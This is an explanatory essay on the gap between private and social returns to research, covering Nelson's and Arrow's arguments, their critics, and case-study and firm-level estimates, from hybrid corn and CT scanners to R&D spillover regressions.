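# Social and private returns to research tools: the economic estimates and what they imply for alignment infrastructure

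## What are private and social returns, and why did Nelson and Arrow expect a gap?

People who pay for research seldom capture all of its value. A firm that finds out why an alloy cracks will sell better parts, but its competitors can study those parts, its customers may get more than they paid for, and engineers in other industries may use the finding in ways the firm never thought of. Economists call the payer's gain the private return to research, and the total gain to everyone, including the payer, the social return. Since about 1960, many economists have expected the social return to be larger and have concluded that firms left to themselves do too little research. Much of the economic case for public funding of science rests on that conclusion.

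Two American economists, Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, gave the argument its usual form. Both had ties to the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. They gave reasons to expect a gap between the two returns but did not measure it.

### The terms, with an example

Suppose a study costs a firm 100 and earns it 120. Other firms and customers gain 250 without paying the firm for it, and one rival loses 50 as its buyers switch to the firm's improved product. The private benefit is 120, and the social benefit is 120 + 250 − 50 = 320. The gap is the social return minus the private return, here 200, though some authors give the ratio of the two instead.

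A spillover is a benefit or loss that research causes to parties who did not pay for it. The example contains one of each, the outsiders' gain of 250 and the rival's loss of 50. The rival's loss is called business stealing, since 50 of the firm's 120 came from the rival and added nothing to the total. Without the outsiders' 250, the study would still have made money for the firm, but society would have spent 100 to get 70. Research can therefore be privately profitable and socially wasteful, and we need data on real companies to know how often this happens.

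Economists state these amounts in two ways. A benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the benefits divided by the cost, which in the example is 1.2 for the firm and 3.2 for society. A rate of return is the yearly interest rate the money would have had to earn to produce the same benefits, and it depends heavily on when the benefits arrive. In the table, only the timing of the benefits changes. Their present values stay at 120 and 320, using a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

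| When the benefits arrive | Benefit-cost ratio, private and social | Private rate of return | Social rate of return | Social rate divided by private rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All after one year | 1.2 and 3.2 | 26% | 236% | 9.1 |
| All after five years | 1.2 and 3.2 | 8.9% | 32.5% | 3.7 |
| In equal yearly amounts for ever | 1.2 and 3.2 | 6% | 16% | 2.7 |

A claim that the social return is "several times" the private return is ambiguous unless readers know the measure used and the assumptions made about delay.

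Using returns to set a budget also requires distinguishing average from marginal returns. Suppose the firm spends another 100 on following up its study, and the follow-up brings society only 90. The average return over the whole 200 is still high, with a benefit-cost ratio of 2.05, but the marginal return, the return on the next dollar spent, has fallen below cost. A high average return therefore shows that past spending was worthwhile, but not that more of the same would be. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, stated that a society should put resources into invention until the expected social benefit of the next unit equals what that unit would bring elsewhere.

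A research tool is something people use mainly to produce further research. Examples include microscopes, strains of laboratory mice, databases of protein structures, statistical programs, benchmarks and measurement standards. Neither Nelson nor Arrow wrote about tools as a class, but both discussed results used mainly in other research.

### Nelson's argument from basic research

Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, asked how much a society should spend on basic research and why private firms would spend less. If a firm can predict what a project will yield and sell the result for its full value to society, it captures the full benefit and will choose the research that society would have chosen. Some applied research comes close to this. Nelson saw a continuous range from applied work, where the goal is fixed in advance, to basic work, where researchers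 change their goal as they learn. He thought that firms capture less of the benefit as research becomes more basic.

The benefits of research are hard to predict. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur inoculated some chickens with a culture that turned out to be weak, and they fell ill and recovered. To avoid wasting the birds, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then turned his research to finding out why. No plan could have listed that result among the expected benefits, but Pasteur was right to keep his plan loose enough to pursue it. In a survey of the economics of invention from the same year, Nelson (1959) similarly argued that technological advance is so hard to predict that established firms sometimes fail to see the profit in radically new inventions.

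If nobody can predict where a research result will be useful, the chance that it will help the firm that paid for it depends on how many fields the firm works in. A company active in chemicals, textiles and electronics is more likely to have a use for a discovery than one with a single product line. Nelson therefore used the breadth of a firm's technological base, and not merely its size or its power in one market, to explain why some firms fund basic research at all. Few firms are broad enough to use most of what basic research produces.

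A firm that cannot use a result might still sell it if it owns it, but Nelson thought the patent system offered little help with this. Basic research mostly produces facts and relationships between facts, which, as he understood the law, were not patentable. These facts often are valuable because they make other research cheaper. For example, an inventor who knows more about the materials tries fewer approaches that fail. A firm in a competitive industry would have to keep such a fact secret to profit from it, and a rival might learn it anyway. Long delays between the start of a project and the first sale also discourage firms, as does risk aversion.

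Nelson argued that society would gain from spending more on basic research. Private laboratories already do some, and a profit-seeking laboratory stops at the point where the next dollar spent would earn the firm just a dollar. If outsiders also benefit, that dollar is worth more than a dollar to society. The argument also assumes that the public does not care whether a private or a public laboratory does the work, and that the public laboratory's marginal costs are no higher. Nelson conceded that basic research is too varied for such comparisons to be exact, and that the case was not airtight. Even if the argument holds in full, it supports more spending without establishing how much.

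Knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it, since reusing it costs nothing, but a firm has the most reason to produce knowledge when it can keep others from using it. No choice of budget removes this conflict. Nelson considered letting very large, diversified firms gain near-monopolies in several markets and relying on them for basic research. He compared that option with cooperative industry laboratories and publicly supported universities, and preferred the universities, where researchers have their own reasons to publish.

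Nearly half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, reported that he still agreed with most of his early work, with one exception. He had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. Courts had allowed patents on purified natural substances, isolated genes and antibodies. He described a patent that covered an antibody that recognizes stem cells, together with "other antibodies" that do the same. An oncologist at Johns Hopkins University had done the research, and one company held the exclusive license. A second company was first to develop a workable way of isolating the cells, but the patent's owners sued, the court found infringement, and the second company in effect closed down.

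A patent on a research finding raises the private return, so it narrows the gap that the 1959 paper had described. But the value of such a finding lies in what later researchers do with it, and the owner can stop them from using it. Nelson complained that economists had analyzed patents as if they always covered final products, where the harm to society is a higher price. They had overlooked patents on things used mainly as inputs to research, which may slow progress. The gap can shrink because the private return has risen or because the social return has fallen, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement.

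### Arrow's three reasons

Nelson had reasoned from the character of scientific work. Arrow started from the theory of competitive markets and asked which of its assumptions fail when the product is information. His chapter, published in a conference volume that Nelson edited, became a founding text of the field. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012) ranks it as his third most cited paper, with more than 5,000 citations. Arrow expected a free-enterprise economy to underinvest in research because research is risky, its producer can appropriate only part of the result, and its use brings increasing returns.

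Some research projects that are worth doing on average will go undone because their risk cannot be fully insured. In the ideal economy of the textbooks, people could insure against any event, and firms would take up every project whose expected return beat the market rate, however uncertain its outcome. In practice, no insurer will cover a research project against failure, because the insurer cannot tell bad luck from poor effort and an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Arrow called this the moral factor (economists now say moral hazard). Investors can spread the risk by holding a little stock in many companies, but managers who no longer bear the full result of their decisions also have weaker incentives. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow thought this solution imperfect.

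A cautious firm may refuse a risky project even when it would keep all the proceeds, so this part of the argument does not depend on spillovers. Comparing social and private returns would show no gap in such a case.

Incomplete appropriation is the part of Arrow's argument closest to Nelson's. It is much harder to keep people who do not pay from using a fact than from using a machine (economists say that the fact has low excludability). Using information in production tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow gave the example of someone who discovers, through elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who used the metal for that purpose would owe the discoverer something. An inventor who heard of the discovery and tested chemically related metals would also owe something, as would everyone who benefited from what that inventor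 found. No patent law could trace and price all these debts, and existing laws are not designed to.

"Increasing returns in use" means that a discovery costs the same whether people apply it once or a million times. A firm that has learned to save fuel in one furnace can save it in a hundred without learning anything more. Once the knowledge exists, its efficient price is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to zero. Nobody earns anything from a discovery sold at that price, but charging more means that some people who could have used it go without. In Arrow's account, property rights in knowledge therefore reward the inventor to the extent that they leave the knowledge underused.

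Arrow considered an invention that lowers the cost of making a product, and generously assumed that the inventor has a perfect patent and can charge any royalty. The following numbers are made up to illustrate his result. Competing firms make a product at a cost of 10 per unit, sell 100 units at that price, and would sell 25 more for every 1 cut from the price. If an invention cuts the cost to 8, the inventor's best royalty is 2 per unit, which keeps the price at 10. The inventor earns 200 and buyers gain nothing, so the private and social benefits are equal, though free use of the invention would have lowered the price to 8 and raised the total gain to 250. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 2, the most profitable royalty is 6, which lowers the price to 8 and raises sales to 150 units. The inventor earns 900 and buyers gain 250 from the lower price, so the social benefit of 1,150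 exceeds the private benefit. With free use of the invention, the social benefit would have been 1,600.

So only the large invention leaves a gap even under ideal patent protection. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. The gap in this example comes from customers who pay less than the product is worth to them, not from imitation or leaks, so stronger patents would not close it.

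Selling information also runs into what Rosenberg and Stern call the disclosure problem. Buyers are not willing to pay before disclosure because they cannot judge what the information is worth, and without enforceable property rights they have no need to pay afterward because they already know it. Arrow supposed that buyers would fall back on what information of the same general class had been worth in the past, which would lead them to offer too little for exceptional information and too much for ordinary information. The problem is worse where ownership is weaker, and secure ownership would remove it because the seller could explain the idea and still charge for its use.

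### Information used only to produce more information

Arrow considered information the major input to invention, apart from the inventor's own talent. He held that this makes the existing difficulties worse, though it adds no new one in principle. Collecting payment for information is much harder when the user builds further research on it than when the user makes goods with it. Its value in research is also "much more conjectural" than in production, so potential buyers are more likely to underestimate it.

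Arrow's most important conclusion from these premises for research tools was that basic research whose output is "only used as an informational input into other inventive activities" is "especially unlikely to be rewarded." The firm that pays for such research will probably profit only if it keeps other firms from using the results, which makes their research less efficient. Arrow added that research should begin with a wide variety of approaches and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. This requires each project to know what the others have learned, which secrecy prevents.

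That sentence, however, is about basic research and information, and how far it applies to tools depends on the tool. An electron microscope is a physical object that only one laboratory can use at a time, and its maker has no more trouble collecting payment than the maker of a lathe. A dataset or program that anyone can copy is much closer to what Arrow had in mind. His second reason, that nobody can say in advance what an input to research will be worth, may also apply to the microscope. His chapter gives no estimate of the effect for either kind of tool.

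### The objection that Arrow compared markets with an ideal

The best-known early attack came from Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz objected less to Arrow's description of markets than to the standard Arrow judged them by. He distinguished a "nirvana approach," which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, from a "comparative institution approach," which compares it with other arrangements that could actually exist (passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). Every real institution falls short of an ideal, so showing that a market does too does not establish whether a government agency would do better.

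The point weakens the argument from risk. If full insurance would make researchers careless, leaving some risk with them is useful, and their resulting caution may be an unavoidable side effect of keeping them diligent. Any way of organizing research would face this problem in some form, and Arrow had not shown that another arrangement would handle it better. The same comparison with alternatives undermines the claim that patents leave knowledge underused. Free access to a discovery is better than paid access only if the discovery gets made, and someone must then fund the research another way, which has its own drawbacks.

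Demsetz's "nirvana" criticism applies less to Arrow than the word suggests. Arrow's summary includes the qualification "as compared with an ideal," and the chapter's closing pages discuss the problems with government funding: officials have no good way to set the total, cost-plus contracts (under which the buyer covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee) invite abuse, and Charles Hitch, also at RAND, had argued that public agencies are biased against risky projects and centralize too much. Demsetz granted that Arrow discusses the problems of replacing the market with government, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023). Still, Arrow wrote that optimal allocation would require finance from government or another body not governed by profit and loss, and Demsetz was entitled to question that step.

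Nelson came to a related view from the opposite political direction. In his 2006 essay, he regretted that he and Arrow had analyzed research largely in terms of market failure. He now thought that economists should study the strengths and limitations of universities directly, and that firms' poor performance at the same work explains little about universities.

Demsetz's objection does not remove the gap between social and private returns. The 250 that outsiders gained in the opening example is a real benefit, whatever one thinks of governments. But a large gap does not show that a subsidy would add more to such benefits than it costs.

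### Can private firms do too much research?

Jack Hirshleifer, of the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more radical challenge in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He showed that a person may profit from knowing something first even if the knowledge is of no use to society. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 next year in a good state of the world or 80 in a bad one. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim on one unit costs 0.3 units of present corn if it pays out in the good state and 0.5 if it pays out in the bad state.

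One person now learns in secret that the good state will come about. Only he knows that his 80 bad-state claims are worthless, so he sells them for 40 and buys 133 more good-state claims, which gives him 333 units next year instead of 200. If everyone had learned the news at the same moment, prices would have adjusted at once and each person would have ended up with the corn they already had. The informed trader's gain comes entirely from the people he trades with, much as the gain from business stealing comes from a rival, so the community should pay nothing for information that an individual would pay a good deal to have first.

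Hirshleifer then let people in his model produce as well as trade. Public news became useful because everyone could direct their investments toward the state that would occur. Private news was still excessively profitable. In his numerical example, the informed person even keeps investing for a state he knows will not occur, because he can still sell claims on that state at the old price.

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everybody will learn in due course, such as tomorrow's weather, and its only advantage is that it comes early. Discovery is finding what will stay hidden until somebody looks, such as the properties of a material or a law of physics. The result about corn applies to foreknowledge. Nelson and Arrow wrote about discovery, where the knowledge itself can raise output, so Hirshleifer's example does not overturn their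 case. It does show that the private motive to be first has no fixed relation to social value.

The same motive drives models of patent races, which Rosenberg and Stern trace to Arrow's analysis of competition and monopoly. That analysis already gave a reason why private incentives to innovate could be excessive. A monopolist that improves its product counts only the increase in its profits, because the new profits partly replace old ones, whereas a newcomer counts all of its new profit, including the part it takes from the monopolist, which is business stealing.

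A race for a patent adds duplication. If a patent is worth 100 to the winner, each laboratory that enters the race might spend 30, follow its own approach, and have an even chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to be first. With two laboratories in the race, each can expect to earn 37.5, so both are willing to enter. A third would lower the expected earnings to about 29, less than the cost, so it stays out. If the invention is worth 100 in all, so that the winner captures everything, one laboratory gives society an expected net benefit of 20 and two give only 15, so the race attracts too much research. If the invention is worth 250 in all, two laboratories give 127.5 and three give 128.75, so the same race attracts too little.

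The gap between social and private returns depends on how large the outside benefits are compared with the waste. The example also accounts for the fact that two laboratories on different paths are more likely to succeed than one, which complaints about duplication tend to leave out. Arrow had argued for such parallel efforts under uncertainty, following Burton Klein, who led the RAND group. The race models also assume a valuable prize for the winner. Basic findings that nobody can own offer little commercial prize, so the models apply most to research close to the market and least to the basic research Nelson had in mind.

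Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether markets supply too much or too little research. In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a book on government support for computing research, the National Academies acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public support and relied on empirical considerations to reaffirm the presumption that markets supply too little. Arrow had expected the question to require empirical work. Nobody could calculate the marginal benefit that his rule required, so he thought the best hope was to estimate the average return on past research, then raise spending if that average was above returns elsewhere and lower it if it was below. He called the difficulties of even this "formidable though possibly not insuperable," and pointed to one encouraging attempt, a study of hybrid corn.

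## What did studies of single innovations find?

The hybrid corn study that Arrow found encouraging was Zvi Griliches's *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958). Griliches compared the total cost of developing this one innovation with its total value to the country. Other economists later did the same for industrial products and for a medical instrument. Some also estimated the innovator's own return, so they could measure the gap between private and social returns.

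### The method in small numbers

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, adapted the method to industry. In *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations Based on the Advanced Technology Program* (1996), he explained the method step by step for a US government agency that wanted to evaluate its research grants.

Suppose a firm invents an alloy that appliance makers can use in place of an older one. The makers' cost per appliance falls from 10 to 8, competition makes them pass the saving on, and yearly sales rise from 100 appliances to 120. The first 100 buyers save 2 each, or 200 in all. The other 20 buyers gain less, because the appliance was not worth 10 to them. If the demand curve (the amount people would buy at each price) is a straight line, they gain 1 each on average. Buyers therefore gain 220 a year in what economists call consumer surplus.

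The inventor earns a profit of 100 a year on the alloy. This profit is also a social benefit, because it is part of what the appliance makers pay for the alloy but uses up no labor or materials. We subtract the profit of 40 a year that the maker of the old alloy loses. If imitators had entered the market, we would add their profits. The social benefit is 220 + 100 − 40 = 280 a year, and the private benefit is 100.

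The inventor spent 500 on researching and launching the alloy, and another firm spent 200 on a failed attempt to make the same thing. If the benefits arrive in equal yearly amounts forever, the rate of return is the yearly benefit divided by the cost. The private return is 100/500, or 20 percent, and the social return is 280/700, or 40 percent.

Mansfield's general formula for the buyers' gain is (P1 − P2) × Q2 × (1 − ½Kn). P1 and P2 are the prices before and after the innovation, Q2 is the quantity sold afterward, K is the price cut as a fraction of the new price, and n is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In the example, K is 0.25 and n is two-thirds, which again gives 220. For most of the innovations Mansfield studied, K was so small that the last factor was close to 1, so errors in n hardly affected the result. The result depended much more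 on the saving per unit, which he estimated from interviews with executives and companies' internal reports.

### Hybrid corn and the figure of 700 percent

Griliches valued hybrid corn by estimating what the country would lose if it disappeared. People often quote his result as a return of about 700 percent. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020), who reassessed the literature on agricultural research, explain that this figure means each dollar of research brought about $7 a year forever. Griliches used ordinary discount rates to convert all costs and benefits to a common date. The benefits were about 70 times the costs at a rate of 10 percent and about 150 times at 5 percent. These ratios roughly match the yearly figure, since $70 invested at 10 percent pays $7 a year and $150 at 5 percent pays $7.50.

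The internal rate of return, the measure used in the alloy example, was 35 to 40 percent. The two figures differ because the benefits came long after the spending began. Suppose a dollar of research brings nothing for 20 years and then $47 a year forever. At 10 percent interest, the dollar would have grown to $6.73 by the time the benefits began, and $47 is 700 percent of that. The internal rate of return on the same project is 29 percent.

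Griliches reported the internal rate at another economist's suggestion, but he objected that it "values a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933," which is what a dollar becomes after 23 years at 40 percent. He preferred to value the 1910 dollar at what some other social investment would have earned. Most later studies of agricultural research used the internal rate anyway. The choice of measure affects how projects rank. Rao and colleagues examined 412 evaluations that reported both an internal rate and a benefit-cost ratio, and found that a project's rank by the first explained only 26 percent of the variation in its rank by the second.

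Berlan and Lewontin (1986), in *The political economy of hybrid corn*, questioned the yield gain that others credited to the hybrids. A smaller gain would lower the estimate in proportion, but at a discount rate of 10 percent the benefits would still cover the research costs unless they were about 70 times smaller. Hybrid corn is therefore good evidence of a high social return, but not of a gap between social and private returns, because Griliches did not estimate what the seed companies or other funders earned.

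### Seventeen industrial innovations

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977) made the first such comparison for industry in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*. They chose 17 innovations at random from the recent innovations of companies willing to cooperate. The sample included products for firms, products for households, and new production processes.

The researchers put much of their work into estimating costs. Because many research projects never reach the market, each firm estimated how much it had spent on such projects for every dollar spent on successful ones, and the researchers scaled up the cost of the innovation to match. They also checked whether anyone else had been working on the same idea. Usually nobody had, but where others had tried and failed, the researchers added that spending to the social cost. In one case a second firm had also succeeded,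 so they counted the benefits only up to the date when its version would have appeared. They ignored benefits after 1973, except for a few recent innovations, for which they used cautious forecasts up to 1980. Furtado (2012), in *Apresentação*, the introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the paper, notes that they even subtracted the cost of removing the waste left by a cleaning product.

*Science and Technology*, a survey for the Canadian government (McFetridge 1995), reports a median social return of 56 percent a year and a median private return of 25 percent. The difference of 31 percentage points is only a rough guide to the typical gap, because the innovation with the median social return may not be the one with the median private return. Returns varied widely between innovations. Mansfield later wrote that a "very substantial number" of the innovations had low or negative private returns,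 but that their social returns tended to be very high.

The US National Science Foundation, which had paid for the study, commissioned two consulting firms, Nathan Associates and Foster Associates, to repeat it on about 40 more innovations. Furtado gives Foster's median returns as 99 percent social and 24 percent private. Foster's study appears to be the one that Tewksbury, Crandall and Crane published in 1980 as *Measuring the Societal Benefits of Innovation*, so the two should probably count as one repetition. McFetridge gives the returns in the 1980 publication as 99 percent social and 27 percent private.

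| Study | Innovations | Median social return | Median private return | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 17 | 56% | 25% | 31 | 2.2 |
| Nathan Associates | 20 | 70% | 36% | 34 | 1.9 |
| Tewksbury, Crandall and Crane | 20 | 99% | 27% | 72 | 3.7 |

The private medians are fairly close, while the social medians differ by a factor of almost two. Each sample has so few innovations that a handful of unusual cases could explain the difference. In all three studies, the median social return is well above the private one. In the Tewksbury sample, three innovations had low private returns and high social ones. McFetridge points out that firms would not have introduced them if they had foreseen the private returns.

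Mansfield and his colleagues also found that the gap was larger for more important innovations, as Arrow's model of royalties had suggested, and for innovations that competitors could imitate cheaply. Once they allowed for the cost of imitation, it made little or no difference whether the innovator had a patent. Patents can still affect the gap by raising the cost of imitation, as they did in later research cited by McFetridge. The analysis explained about two-thirds of the variation in the gap among the product innovations, but Mansfield warned that the sample was small and old.

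### CT scanners

A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines many X-ray measurements into an image of a slice through the body. An engineer at the British company EMI invented the scanner while working on pattern recognition and computer storage, and EMI began selling it in 1973. In *Economic Analysis of Product Innovation* (1990), Manuel Trajtenberg estimated the return on the research that improved CT scanners over the following decade.

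Trajtenberg inferred the value of better scanners from what American hospitals and clinics chose to buy. He could not start from a saving per unit, because a better scanner does not simply lower a cost. If many buyers chose an expensive scanner that took sharper pictures than a cheaper rival, the sharper pictures must have been worth the extra money to them. He used a statistical model of market shares, prices and features to estimate the value of improvements in scanning time, image quality and other features, then added up the buyers' gains. He did not estimate the value of the original invention compared with ordinary X-rays.

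McFetridge puts the social return at 270 percent and derives the figure in a footnote. The benefits to American users were 69.2 times the cost of American research, or 37.3 times the cost of research worldwide. Multiplying these ratios by a discount rate of 5 percent gives yearly payments of 346 and 187 percent of the research cost, which average roughly 270. The figure is therefore comparable with Griliches's 700 percent, but not with Mansfield's 56. The higher ratio omits the cost of foreign research that benefited American hospitals, and the lower one omits the gains of foreign hospitals, so a consistent worldwide ratio could be above 37.3.

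Trajtenberg did not calculate a private return, but he noted that about half the firms lost money on their scanners. Fifteen firms entered the market between 1973 and 1978, and only eight remained by 1988. EMI led for five years but had dropped out by 1980. The survivors had all sold X-ray equipment before scanners, and McFetridge attributes their success to selling and servicing both products for the same radiologists, not to better technology. So the makers of an instrument can do badly even when they can charge for every unit. Secrecy and patents would not have helped a company that lacked the sales network.

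The case is weaker evidence about research tools than it may seem. Hospitals use CT scanners mainly to diagnose patients, and the estimate measures what the scanners were worth to those hospitals. It does not separately include the value of what medical researchers later learned with them.

### How the choice of cases affects the gap

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) object that economists rarely study failures, even though research often fails. Leaving failures out overstates both the social and the private return. Suppose the failures that accompany each success like the alloy double both the private and the social cost. The private return then falls from 20 to 10 percent and the social return from 40 to 20 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 to 10 percentage points, but the social return is still twice the private return.

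This objection applies most strongly to hybrid corn and CT scanners, since nobody picked them at random. Mansfield insisted that his sample was "not confined to winners," and his adjustment for abandoned projects addresses part of the problem. But his sample was not strictly random, because some firms refused to take part to avoid disclosing their data.

Choosing cases by commercial success can also make the gap look too small, because it excludes innovations that lost money for their makers but were valuable to others, such as the three in the Tewksbury sample. Even a project that fails outright may have value if it helps a later one succeed. Tewksbury and his colleagues found one such project, which had a negative social return, and it is hard to say how much of the later benefit should be credited to each project.

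None of the samples includes projects that firms turned down, and these matter most for the argument that firms do too little research. A low private return on a finished innovation does not mean that the firm expected a low return. Mansfield had data on 57 new products and processes from one large company. The company's profit forecasts a year after development were off from the final figure by a factor of two or more for 50 percent of the processes and 62 percent of the products. Firms sometimes overestimate their own profits and so take on projects that mostly benefit others. The studies cannot show how often firms forecast correctly and therefore reject such projects.

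The estimates are also averages. Jones and Summers explain that case studies often pool the costs and benefits of many related innovations because separating the contribution of each is too difficult. If firms carry out their best projects first, the marginal return is lower than the average. If the ratio in Mansfield's medians held, a further project with a private return of 10 percent would have a social return of about 22 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of 31. But Mansfield also found that social returns were high even where private returns were low, which suggests that the gap could be just as wide for projects that are barely profitable.

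The case studies mostly leave out later uses in other research, which makes the social return, and therefore the gap, look too small. McFetridge reports that Griliches, in a later survey, distinguished between sharing the benefits of an existing innovation, as when buyers pay less or imitators copy a product, and what he considered a real spillover, when one innovation makes others possible. These studies mainly measure the first kind of benefit. Mansfield wrote that none of his innovations had led directly to innovations in other industries, so he had no benefits of the second kind to count. His estimates may be fairly complete for the products he studied, but a research tool is useful mainly for the further work it makes possible, and his sample contained no examples of that.

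## How large is the gap among firms?

Economists have also studied the accounts of hundreds or thousands of companies at once. They estimate how much more a firm sells, with a given number of workers and machines, when it has done more research and development (R&D), and how much more it sells when other firms have done more. This avoids the bias toward successful projects in case studies, because a company's R&D budget also pays for its failures.

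However, if a study finds that a firm's sales do not respond to research elsewhere in its industry, there may be no spillovers, or business stealing may be offsetting large helpful ones. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013).

### Close in technology or close in the market

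They measured the similarity of two firms' technologies separately from the similarity of their markets. A battery maker and a paint maker may hold patents in the same branches of chemistry without ever competing for a customer, so research by one should help the other. Two firms that treat the same disease by unrelated methods can learn little from each other, and research by one hurts the other. Enough pairs of firms are close in only one of these respects that they could estimate each effect separately.

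Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the study with 15 more years of data. They sorted each firm's patents into the 426 classes of the US patent office and calculated how far the shares of any two firms overlap:

closeness = (sum of the products of the two firms' shares in each class) ÷ √(sum of the first firm's squared shares × sum of the second firm's squared shares)

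Closeness is 1 for two firms that spread their patents over the classes in the same proportions, and 0 for two firms with no class in common. Suppose firm A has half its patents in batteries and half in coatings, and firm B has all its patents in batteries. Their closeness is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1), or 0.71. If firm B has an R&D stock of 100 (its past research spending, with older spending counted for less), it adds 71 to the pool of outside research that firm A can learn from. Firm A's technology pool is the sum of these contributions from all other firms. The same calculation using shares of sales in 473 industries instead of patent shares gives the pool of research by firm A's rivals. The correlation between the two pools is about 0.43, so firms with a large technology pool often do not have a large rival pool.

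Lucking and colleagues then estimated how firms respond to each pool. Their sample contained 1,985 listed US companies, compared with 705 in the original study, and ran to 2015, though the patent data ended in 2006. When the technology pool was 1 percent larger, a firm's sales were 0.24 percent higher with its own workers, machines and R&D held constant, and its market value relative to its assets was 0.32 percent higher. When the rival pool was 1 percent larger, a firm's market value was 0.086 percent lower. So both kinds of spillover exist, and business stealing is the smaller one. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen had found business stealing strongest in pharmaceuticals, which Lucking and colleagues attributed to "me-too" drugs, close substitutes for a drug already on sale.

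The new data also showed, as the original study had not, that firms whose rivals did more research took out fewer patents, or less cited ones, but spent slightly more on R&D themselves. When rivals did 10 percent more research, a firm's R&D relative to sales was about 0.5 percent higher. (The paper's text gives 5.4 percent, but its coefficient of 0.054 implies a tenth of that.) One would expect a small response like this if firms do research partly to keep up with each other, as in a patent race.

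### Tax credits as a natural experiment

These correlations could arise without spillovers. When a technology becomes promising, every firm that works on it may spend more on research and sell more, even if none learns from the others. To rule this out, researchers need a natural experiment, a change imposed from outside that lets them compare affected and unaffected cases.

Tax changes can alter a firm's technology pool for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. The US federal government and many states give tax credits for R&D, and they have changed the rates at different times. If a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there do more of it, which enlarges the technology pool of firms elsewhere that hold similar patents. Lucking and colleagues used the addresses of inventors on patents to estimate how much of its research each firm did in each state. From this they calculated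 each firm's tax cost of research, and they used only the part of each pool that these tax costs predict. The comparison is sound if one firm's tax credit affects other firms only through its research.

With this method, the effect of the technology pool on sales rose from 0.24 to 0.29 percent, and the effect of the rival pool on market value stayed at about −0.085. The effect of the technology pool on market value fell by two-thirds, to 0.10. Lucking and colleagues suspect that good news about a technology had been raising both share prices and research budgets. Their calculation of returns uses the first two effects but not this one.

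### The calculation

Lucking and colleagues took their formulas from the 2013 study:

social return = (Y/G)(ψ1 + ψ2)

private return = (Y/G)(ψ1 − σγ1)

Y is a firm's yearly output and G is its R&D stock. ψ1 (psi) is the percentage rise in the firm's output when its own R&D stock grows by 1 percent, and ψ2 is the percentage rise when the technology pool grows by 1 percent. Multiplying by Y/G, which is 2.345 for the median firm, turns these percentages into dollars of output per dollar of research.

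γ1 (gamma) is the effect of the rival pool on market value, which is negative. A firm that loses value to a rival loses it partly because it sells less and partly because prices fall. σ (sigma) is the part due to lower output, and Lucking and colleagues assume that it is one half. The private formula subtracts a negative number, so business stealing raises the private return: the firm gains the output that its rivals lose. The social formula leaves business stealing out because the gain and the loss cancel.

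With the estimates filled in, the returns are:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 percent

The gap is 44.1 percentage points, and the ratio is a little over 4. The original study had put the social return at 55.0 percent and the private return at 20.7 percent, a gap of 34.3 points and a ratio of 2.7. (The figure of 0.231 comes from a version of the sales estimate that ignores rivals. The full version gives 0.236, which would raise the social return to 58.9 percent.)

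These are marginal returns, so they are closer than Mansfield's averages to what Arrow's rule for research spending requires. Each year, another dollar of research by the typical firm adds 3.5 cents to its own output without taking anything from rivals, shifts 10.1 cents of output from rivals to the firm, and adds 54.2 cents to the output of firms with similar technology. About three-quarters of the private return is therefore business stealing. A firm that could not take customers from its rivals would have little reason to do this research, although the research would be just as valuable to society.

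The formulas assume that all firms have equal sales and R&D and are equally connected to other firms, and that every estimated effect is causal. They also count only the output of listed American companies, so they leave out gains to foreign firms, start-ups and university laboratories that learn from a company's research, as well as benefits such as better health that do not appear in anyone's sales.

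Both figures are also gross returns, which don't subtract the value lost as knowledge ages. Frontier Economics' *Rate of Return to Investment in R&D* (2023), a review for the UK government, notes that most studies assume a firm's knowledge loses 15 percent of its value each year. At that rate, a dollar of research that earns the firm 13.6 cents in the first year earns it 91 cents in all, less than the firm spent even before counting interest. Firms would be unlikely to keep spending at a loss, so the private return is probably higher than 13.6 percent, or the knowledge lasts longer than most studies assume.

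Knowledge may keep its value to society longer than its value to the firm. Copying destroys the owner's advantage but leaves the knowledge as useful as before, and Lucking and colleagues, following Griliches, think the social rate of depreciation could be close to zero. If so, the gap after depreciation is wider than 44 points.

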